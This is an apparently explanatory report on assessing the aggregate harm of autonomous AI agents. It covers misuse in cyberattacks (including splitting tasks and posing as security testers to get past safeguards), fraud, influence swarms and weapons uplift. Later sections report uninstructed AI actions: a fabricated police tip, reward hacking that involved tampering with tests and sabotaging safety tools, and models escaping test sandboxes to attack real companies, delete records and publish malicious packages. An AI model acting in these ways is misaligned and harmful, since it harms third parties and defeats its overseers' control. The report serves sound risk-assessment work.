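# Autonomous harmful capabilities of generative AI: classifying them and assessing their total harm to society

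## Autonomous capabilities, deployments and aggregate harm

Generative AI systems learn patterns from large amounts of data and use them to produce new text, images or computer code. Since about 2024, developers have increasingly connected these systems to software that lets them take actions as well as generate content. An autonomous capability is the ability of an AI system to complete a multi-step task with little or no human direction along the way. Most such tasks are useful, like repairing a program or reconciling accounts, but some are harmful. Harm can also occur without anyone intending it, when a system does something nobody asked for or when thousands of systems take the same action in the same week and the action would be harmless on its own.

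Testing a product shows how often it goes wrong, but assessing the harm to a whole society also requires knowing how many copies are running, what they can access, and what happens when their effects accumulate on the same people or institutions.

### From model to agent

A generative model on its own turns an input into an output, such as a text answer to a user's question. The output changes nothing else until somebody acts on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from these earlier systems by their ability to take actions that directly affect their surroundings and the systems they connect to.

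An agent is a generative model connected to software and tools that let it take a series of actions towards a goal. Typical tools are a web browser, a file system, an email account and a memory. Engineers call the tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding", a term also used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

The parts work in a loop. The user states a goal, and the scaffolding passes it to the model with a list of the available tools. The model produces a request, such as to open a folder. The scaffolding carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then produces another request, perhaps to read one of the files. The loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished, the system reaches a limit on steps or spending, or a person steps in. Because a model can take in only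 a limited amount of text at once, the scaffolding also saves notes and feeds them back later, which long tasks depend on.

The number of steps an agent takes alone depends largely on its settings. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, notes that the same coding agent can ask permission before each command or, if configured differently, run many commands from a single prompt. In a 2025 survey of practitioners that Stein cites, Pan and colleagues found that 68% restricted their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a human intervened.

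Deployments are a better unit than models for counting harm, because the same model can run in a harmless chat window and in an agent with access to a payroll system. A deployment is one installation or use of an AI system by one organisation or person for one purpose. A bank that runs the same agent for customer service and for fraud checks has two deployments, with different tools and different ways to fail.

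### Capability, propensity and affordance

Whether a deployment causes harm depends on what the system can do, what it tends to do, and what it has access to. Tests often measure only one of these, so readers have to make assumptions about the others.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability, under which a system has the capability to do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The word "tried" is in quotation marks because the definition does not require software to want anything. Under this definition, a failed test is only weak evidence that a system lacks a capability, because the testers may have given it a bad prompt or the wrong tools.

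Propensity is what a system tends to do when it has several options. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance and $500 with a 1% chance. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A model that can do this arithmetic will still choose badly if it is too cautious or too reckless. In the paper's experiments, differences in propensity predicted differences in performance between systems with similar capabilities.

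*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats the propensity to use a dangerous capability as necessary evidence of how likely that capability is to hurt anyone. It also warns that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. The relevant propensity is the agent's readiness to comply when a criminal directs it or, when nobody intends harm, a habit such as working around an obstacle instead of stopping to ask.

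*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines an affordance as a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that is available to a system. Examples include passwords, payment cards and permission to delete files. Stein lists cases in which agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and traces them to tools that could take irreversible actions. An agent without such tools might have produced an equally mistaken plan, but it could not have deleted the database.

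Affordances are easier for the organisation running an agent to change than capabilities or propensities. Capabilities and propensities usually come with the model, but the organisation decides which accounts to connect. *The Loss of Control Playbook* therefore suggests asking whether the task needs each affordance.

### Risk, and three quantities that people confuse

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on AI risk, including a profile for generative AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The simplest composite is expected harm, the probability multiplied by the size of the loss. This measure is convenient because expected harms can be added together, but it gives the same value to a certain loss of $1,000 and a one-in-a-million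 chance of losing $1 billion, which few governments would treat alike.

Per-deployment risk is the probability and size of harm from one deployment, considered on its own. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $50,000 loss. Its expected harm is 50 cents a year. A business that saves hours of work every week by using the agent would be right to accept that risk.

Across a million deployments, the same risk gives an expected loss of $500,000 a year, from about ten separate incidents. If the failures are independent, the chance of a year without any is less than 1 in 20,000, so a risk that is negligible for each user is a near certainty for an insurer or a regulator. If the deployments share a model and therefore its faults, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, the average is still ten incidents a year, but they may happen at the same time.

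Deployments can also cause harm together that none would cause alone. A telephone line that can take 100 calls an hour works normally at 90 and fails at 500, though no single caller is responsible. Stein describes how agents could flood government websites or emergency lines built for human use, or set off a bank run by withdrawing money simultaneously, but judges these structural risks to be still mostly theoretical. Testing one agent more carefully would not reveal these risks, because each agent may be working exactly as its user intended.

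Aggregate harm takes in both kinds. It is the total harm from all deployments together over a stated period, including harm that arises only from their number or interaction. Write *pᵢ* for the probability that deployment *i* causes a harmful event in that period and *hᵢ* for the size of the harm. Then, in expected terms:

*H = (p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ) + I*

Here *n* is the number of deployments, and *I* is the correction for their number and interaction. The correction can be negative. For example, two criminal groups that break into the same company may not both collect a ransom, so adding up the damage expected from each group alone would overstate the total. The correction is positive when deployments overload a service, but it can stay at zero for years before rising steeply.

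None of these figures measures how much harm the AI system has added. An assessor needs a baseline to measure that, which is the harm that would occur without the system. NIST observes that the notion of harm presumes a baseline scenario that the harmful factor makes worse. Its discussion of biased outputs uses examples in which a person ends up worse off than with no AI system at all. A company launching a product will often prefer to compare it with a world in which competitors' models are already on sale. Both comparisons are legitimate, but for different questions. If five companies each show that their product adds almost nothing to the harm the other four already make possible, all five findings can be true while the total harm keeps growing.

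### How many agents there are, and what they can act on

No public register of deployments exists, so estimates of their number are based on indirect evidence. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), studied the tools agents can use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024 for connecting agents to outside software. Developers publish small programs called MCP servers, each of which offers an agent one or more tools.

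Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery and found 73,338 candidate servers. After removing duplicates and servers with no stars (the marks users give to projects they like), Stein used a language model to filter out documentation and unrelated code. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. The model then sorted the tools into three types: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. To check the sorting, 14 people with graduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 items without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on a tool's type 81% of the time.

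To measure use rather than publication, Stein counted monthly downloads from the two main public package registries, which covered 3,854 of the servers. The download figures changed greatly over roughly a year.

| Measure in Stein's study | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | about 4,900 (January 2025) | 177,436 |
| Server downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
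| Action tools from registered companies, share of downloads | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers that can handle payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |

A chart caption in AISI's summary, *How are AI Agents used?*, starts the rise in action tools at 24% instead of 27%, but the trend is the same. General-purpose tools let an agent control a browser or a whole computer, or run any code, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved the ability to act. These tools are hard to police by type. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious risk, but a browser can fetch either a needed document or malware.

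Most of this activity is still technical, with software and IT accounting for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools support work of medium consequence, such as administering computer systems. Finance is the exception, with more action tools than the general pattern predicts. Stein also found servers for filing taxes, managing medication, navigating drones and drafting legal documents, though in high-stakes occupations the tools tend to do the less critical parts of the job.

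The 65% figure is a share of downloads, and each installation may lead to many actions or none. Stein also had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server, so a server with one reading tool and three writing tools raises the action share even if its users only read. The data also exclude private tools and ready-made connectors inside commercial chatbots. They are good evidence that developers have moved towards agents that can change things, but only weak evidence of how often agents do so in daily business.

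Company figures give a better sense of scale. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in total, but that includes people who use ChatGPT only for simple requests such as recipes. On June 2, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users for Codex, the company's agent for coding and other computer work. About a fifth were knowledge workers rather than developers, and that group was growing more than three times as fast. By the end of September, Codex and a newer product, ChatGPT Work, together had more than 35 million weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report on DevDay. That is about 3% of OpenAI's total. The June and September figures cover different products, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

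The number of users also differs from the number of deployments. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed Codex usage for OpenAI and found that more than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. Over the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. One person may therefore account for several long-running deployments, while a single company installation may serve a thousand staff. An assessor who uses the number of users as *n* could make *n* too high or too low.

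### Three cases and the order of an assessment

The following cases are invented. The harm comes from different sources, so the part of the sum that is hardest to estimate accurately also differs.

In the intrusion case, criminal groups use an agent to scan company networks for weaknesses, break in, and copy files for extortion. The criminals pick the targets and collect the money. Deployments are few, but each can do serious damage. Criminals also broke into networks before they had agents, so the harm added by agents depends heavily on how much harm the criminals would have done without them.

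In the office-agent case, ordinary firms give agents access to email, shared files and purchasing. Sometimes an agent exceeds its task without any employee or attacker telling it to. For example, it might delete records that another department needs when asked to tidy a folder, or send a customer an internal document when asked to chase an invoice. Most of these mistakes cost little to repair, but the harm could add up because there are so many offices.

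In the filing case, people and businesses use agents to prepare submissions to a public office, such as objections to a planning decision or requests for a review. Each deployment is harmless when judged alone, since every submission is lawful, accurate and sent at the user's request. But the office only has enough staff for the number of submissions people used to write by hand. When agents multiply that number, the queue grows, and applicants with urgent claims wait longer along with everyone else.

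An assessment of any of them runs through the same steps in the same order:

1. Identify the harmful tasks or outcomes that agents could bring about, the capabilities and affordances these require, and whether a malicious user, an uninstructed action or sheer numbers would set them off.
2. Classify them under an established scheme such as NIST's, so that different assessors count the same harm once and under the same name.
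3. Estimate the per-deployment risk, the number of deployments and the effect of their interaction, and compare the total with the baseline.
4. Decide whether that total is acceptable and, if it is too high, who has to bring it down.
5. Check the estimate after release against incidents and data on actual use, and go back to whichever earlier step produced the wrong figure.

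## Autonomous capabilities that malicious users can direct

In the intrusion case, an agent does much of the criminals' work between choosing a target and collecting the money. Agents can do a similar share of the work in fraud and political influence campaigns, and a smaller share in attempts to make chemical or biological weapons. Each of these activities is a sequence of steps, and when an agent makes one step quick or cheap, the attacker is still limited by whichever step remains slow or expensive. An assessor therefore needs to know both which steps the agent takes over and which it leaves to the attacker.

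The evidence is uneven. We know from incidents that something happened, but not how often it happens. Tests measure what a system can do under conditions the tester chose. Where there are neither incidents nor tests, we have only arguments for the risk, which may still be good enough to act on, but we can't estimate *p* or *h* from them.

### Finding and exploiting software flaws

To attack a network, someone has to map its systems, find a flaw or a stolen password that works, get in, move from the first machine to more valuable ones, and sort through the data there. Each stage used to need trained people, so a group could handle only as many victims as it had staff for.

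In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected a campaign in which agents did most of this work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

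The group had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The software split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of the model, so each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed in their prompts to work for security firms that were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that the model carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to breaking in, and decided which data to take. In one typical sequence, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

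Anthropic based the 80–90% figure on the pace and volume of requests, so it measures the model's share of the effort. Without the model, the damage might not have been 80–90% lower, because a state-sponsored group could have hired more people. The model also often overstated its results, giving passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything it reported.

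Attackers with fewer resources were using similar methods within months. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. After breaking into one software provider, they took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

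One French-speaking activist pursued 42 targets connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from legitimate AI customers, so the activist paid for none of the computing. A separate group, which included two undergraduates, kept agents searching for flaws in security products while its members were away. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in a month.

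In all these operations, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned them into money. Anthropic observes that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. Autonomy let attackers handle more victims at once, but the severity of each break-in depended on other things, such as what the victim had stored. These cases can't show how common such attacks are, because they are the most notable ones Anthropic found and it sees only the use of its own models. In a broader analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they coordinate agents and no longer for their technical skill.

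It is harder to tell whether the total number of attacks has grown. On September 22, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still saw no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency announced a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

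These statements can all be true, because a criminal who switches from working by hand to using an agent increases the number of AI-assisted attacks without increasing the total number of attacks. The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker nothing previously out of reach. The changes were in speed, persistence and cost.

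Tests show a much sharper change than the incident reports do. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design and build. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

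| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The figures for the two older ranges come from AISI's testing in spring 2026, and those for Zero Energy from its December results. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. One GPT-6.2 Astra run took just over five hours and cost about $50. A thousand runs at the $168 median would cost $168,000, which a successful extortion group could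 pay from one ransom.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results do not show what the public could get from the released product. A range can also be easier to attack than a real target. AISI notes that its earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But a fixed computing budget can understate what a determined attacker would achieve. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rose by a similar amount each time the computing budget was multiplied by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off.

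AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI as finding that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly outperformed the faster trend.

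Results from AI laboratories and their outside testers also show models improving at cyber tasks, though real software is still harder for them than a cyber range. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". In its September 2026 system card, a report on model tests and risks, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest models for cyber tasks so far.

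OpenAI has gone further and rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the level at which its policy requires the strictest safeguards. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. AISI believes its Zero Energy results support that rating.

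Safeguards are therefore an important limit on attackers who use the leading commercial models. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement against a single attacker, but when thousands of people try, one of them is likely to find a prompt that works, and everyone else can copy it.

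Other attackers avoid refusals by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the shorter gap also held for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November 2026, open-weight models would match it between about March and June 2027. These dates are only a rough guide, because AISI warns that its finding can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in performance.

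Wide access to agents changes which organisations are worth attacking. A skilled human team goes after large companies because its time is expensive. Agents make it profitable to attack a dental practice or a village council, which may have no security staff. Many attackers may also exploit the same flaw in the days between the release of a fix and its installation, when the number of victims depends more on how many attackers are looking for targets than on how skilled the best attacker is.

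### Fraud and extortion

A fraudster has to find victims, learn enough about them to be believable, and keep up a conversation until they pay. Agents can do most of this, but they cannot easily appear in person or on a live video call. Somebody still has to receive the money and hide where it went.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024), the best-known controlled study of the first contact with a target, tested phishing emails on 101 volunteers. In the fully automated group, an AI tool collected public information about each person and wrote the email, and 54% of recipients clicked the link. Emails by human experts had the same click rate, and a generic phishing email got 12%. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could not have detected small differences between the AI and the experts. It also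 measured clicks, and most people who click a link do not lose money.

The most detailed evidence of what happens after first contact comes from an incident involving dating apps. Anthropic found that an app studio in China had used Claude to build more than 20 of these apps and to run most of the profiles on them, while advertising the service as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent them about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. Once users had used up their message allowance, they had to buy coins to continue.

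AI had made the conversations cheap, but the studio still had to pay human workers. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, who made video calls and followed users on social media to convince suspicious users that the app was genuine. Even these workers chose their replies from suggestions written by another AI model.

The case also shows the limits of a safeguard that examines one conversation at a time. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no exchange revealed how the business made money. In a few of the sampled exchanges, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and the model identified the harm in its reasoning but replied in character. Anthropic published no figures on how many users paid or how much they lost. An assessor can use the case to estimate how many people were exposed, but would need payment records or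 complaints to estimate the harm.

To extort a victim after stealing data, an attacker needs material that the victim would pay to keep private, and finding it in a terabyte of files used to take many hours of reading. In the incidents that Anthropic describes, agents extracted and organised such material, while people decided whom to threaten and how much to ask. One Russian-speaking group took about 26 gigabytes from a victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, either as a ransom or by selling the data. ShinyHunters affiliates put stolen records on a public website to press a technology provider to pay. The amount demanded is a poor estimate of *h*, because some victims refuse to pay and others lose more in repairs than the criminals asked for.

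When thousands of people can run such schemes, the number of attempts can grow much faster than total losses, because fraudsters compete for the same victims and a person who has already lost their savings has little left to take. The volume of attempts may also cause harm beyond the money stolen, since people who receive fifty convincing false messages a month may stop answering their real bank. This effect is plausible, but there is no measurement of it in the incidents above.

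### Influence campaigns run by many coordinated accounts

Covert influence campaigns once needed many people to write posts, run false accounts and reply to critics in several languages. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder et al., 2026), a policy article in *Science*, argues that agents could replace nearly all of them. It defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories and work towards a shared aim across platforms, with little human oversight. The agents vary their tone and adapt to how people respond.

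These features matter because older networks of false accounts were easy to recognise by their repetition, and accounts with different histories, opinions and ways of spelling are harder to recognise. The main danger, according to the article, is a false impression of consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to believe, so a swarm might change opinions even if no single message is persuasive. This argument concerns what the technology makes possible, and the article contains no measurement of a swarm that changed an election.

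Experiments show that conversational models can change people's political opinions once they are talking to the model. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK and found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. But the participants had agreed to take part and had a reason to keep reading. A covert campaign first has to find an audience, and the incidents suggest that most fail to do so.

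Anthropic describes nine influence operations that used Claude and rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content confined to one community on one platform, to six. A French advertising agency ran about 70 invented news sites and more than 250 false commenting accounts. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response, and it placed the operation in category two. A Turkish technology company sold a platform with about 1,000 false accounts, aimed at voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. Anthropic placed this operation in category two as well. The platform's dashboard showed millions of views and likes for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify those figures, and the software was designed to inflate them.

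A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic did better, reaching category four. It had far fewer outlets than the advertising agency, but one was a real radio station that broadcast daily. Across the nine cases, the widest genuine reach came through state media. Agents had made the writing easy, but the campaigns still lacked channels that people already listened to or trusted.

The low ratings offer only limited reassurance, because Anthropic often detects an operation while its operators are still preparing it and closes their accounts before they have built an audience. In those cases, a low rating reflects successful early detection, which an operator using an open-weight model would not have faced. Anthropic also can no longer observe an operation directly once it goes live and has to rely on public reports.

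If thousands of operators ran campaigns, attention would become even scarcer, and many campaigns would cancel each other out or reach mainly other false accounts. The total harm could still grow, because genuine petitions and protests lose some of their force if readers learn that any online crowd may be artificial. Adding up the votes changed by each campaign would omit this loss, which belongs in the correction *I* from the formula for aggregate harm.

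### Help with chemical or biological weapons

The human work that a model can replace in weapons development is mostly intellectual. It can summarise research, suggest an experimental plan, analyse data and help find out why a procedure failed. The attacker still has to obtain materials and equipment and do careful practical work without being noticed, often over months. Much of the disagreement about this risk concerns how far better advice makes up for a lack of practical skill.

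*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a controlled trial led by the research organisation Active Site, tested whether AI models helped 153 beginners complete laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. About 5% of those with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and it used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than those of late 2026.

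Laboratories now draw more worrying conclusions about attackers with substantial resources. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help synthesize known chemical and biological weapons. It judges that the model does not reach the next threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but says this judgment is much less clear than it was for earlier models. It also concludes that without safeguards Mythos 5 could give well-resourced attackers significant uplift. The trial does not contradict this, because beginners may fail when they can't handle the equipment, while a well-funded team with trained staff may be held up by exactly the problems that a model is good at solving.

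Direct evidence from actual use is ambiguous. Anthropic has published five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also serve a weapons programme, but it does not assert that any of them intended harm. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a bird flu virus. Automated filters blocked this kind of work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used older, weaker ones. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research at a user's request. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to make a virus less dangerous.

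In these incidents, people evaded access controls to do research with both peaceful and harmful uses, but none of the incidents was an attack. They show that one company's refusal may achieve little on its own. One of the services took questions that Claude would have refused and sent them to more permissive models from other developers. After Anthropic closed the service's accounts, its operator was back within days. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

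The effect of wide access is also different here, because almost nobody who has the capability wants to use it. The expected number of successful attacks is roughly the number of people with access, multiplied by the share who would try and by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people would try and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If AI raises that chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.01 to 0.1. A survey of users would show no change, and 999 of every 1,000 attempts would still fail. Nobody has good estimates of the real numbers, which is why laboratories rely so heavily on tests of capability.

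### Motive, money and the gains to defenders

Some security experts doubt that greater capability will lead to much more harm. They argue that plenty of people could already commit fraud or buy hacking tools, but lack of interest, fear of prison or the difficulty of collecting money safely holds them back. The evidence supports part of this view. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC considers AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. In the cases above, people kept control of choosing victims and collecting payment, the steps that depend most on motive and money.

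The number of attacks can rise even if criminals' motives stay the same. A criminal who expects a 10% chance of a $100,000 ransom from a small company would make $10,000 on average from the attempt, before costs. If the labour costs $20,000, the attack is not worthwhile, but if an AI agent reduces that cost to $2,000, the attack makes an average profit of $8,000. Anthropic similarly reasons that cheaper labour makes previously marginal targets worthwhile while the possible payoffs stay largely the same. Criminals' capacity to launder payments and victims' willingness to pay would then limit the number of such attacks.

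The objection is stronger for biological weapons, where there is seldom any profit and very few people want the outcome. It is weaker for political activists, who often have plenty of motive but little money. The activist with 42 targets, for example, used stolen access keys to avoid the cost and agents to do the work of a team.

Defenders also benefit from having the same models. During a two-week exercise, AISI used leading models to search a test copy of its own research platform for configuration errors, and its staff fixed several real problems. Martin reported in November that large technology providers were correcting hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Once a developer fixes a flaw and users install the fix, the flaw is closed to all attackers at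 once, and no attacker has an equivalent advantage.

The difficult step is getting users to patch. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official whose views Martin reported in September, argues that defenders cannot yet let AI work as freely as attackers can. A hospital that lets an agent change its live systems risks causing the kind of harm it was trying to prevent, such as an outage, while an attacker whose agent breaks something loses an hour and tries elsewhere. Attackers can also automate their response to new defences. In one Russian espionage operation, agents checked whether security products had started detecting the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it was no longer detected.

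Defenders also benefit unequally. A large software company can search its code with the best models before criminals do, while a small firm with an old server and no technical staff benefits only if somebody installs the update. The NCSC's November warning was about organisations like this, which neglect basic precautions and now have less time to correct their mistakes. AI could therefore make well-run networks safer but still increase total harm for some years if attacks shift towards the many badly run ones.

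In the other three areas, defenders depend on different institutions. Banks can delay suspicious payments, platforms can look for accounts that behave as a group, and suppliers can screen orders for dangerous biological materials. These defenses target steps that agents have not made easy, so they remain useful even when an attacker has a model without safeguards. The company that built the model has little control over them and learns little from its pre-release tests about how well they work.

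## Harmful actions that no one instructed

An agent can also do harm that nobody wants. For example, an office agent asked to tidy a folder might delete another department's records. This is an uninstructed action, a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. Screening out malicious users does not prevent it. The deletion can go unnoticed for a long time, because the employee who made the request sees a tidy folder and has no reason to look further.

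Several organisations disclosed uninstructed actions by AI systems in 2026 that affected real companies and public bodies. Most happened during safety tests, which leave complete logs, so we know far more about these cases than about most AI accidents in offices. However, the test conditions were often unlike those in an office.

### How an ordinary task leads to harm

No set of instructions lists everything an agent should avoid. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and included a Philadelphia police tip form. The model submitted a tip about a person "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police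 a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not prohibit submitting forms.

That gap explains why the model submitted a form, but not why it invented evidence. Most people given the same instructions would have understood that they shouldn't write a false witness statement. Anthropic could have prevented this tip by prohibiting the model from submitting forms, but an agent that needs a rule for every such case will eventually encounter a case that nobody anticipated.

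Other agents have clear enough instructions but keep going after the permitted methods fail. An employee who can't open a restricted file will usually ask a colleague for access, but an agent receives the error message as its next input, and its model may respond by trying another way to open the file. Anthropic calls this tendency recklessness when the agent is willing to cause harm in narrow pursuit of its task.

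Training can encourage harmful actions that no one instructed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score only approximates what the developer wants. If a coding exercise gives points for passing tests, a model can earn them by tampering with the tests instead of repairing the program. Researchers call this reward hacking. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper by Anthropic on a model trained in real coding environments. The model went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do so.

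Reward hacking is a less certain explanation for the incidents of 2026. Anthropic searched its training for the source of the faulty reasoning in the most serious incident and found no single cause. The faulty reasoning did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it.

How much damage any of these faults does depends on the agent's affordances, such as permission to delete files.

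### The incidents of 2026

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated environment during a test of their cyber skills. The models then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to Fortune (2026), the disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests.

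Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on the company's search of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents, involving six runs. In each incident, the model's task was to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

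Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get into the company's database. The third model, an internal research prototype, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

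Anthropic found all three incidents on July 24, the day after its review began, though the earliest dated from April. It had managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of logs that the first search had missed. Anthropic reported in September that a wider search of about 481 million logs had found no others as serious.

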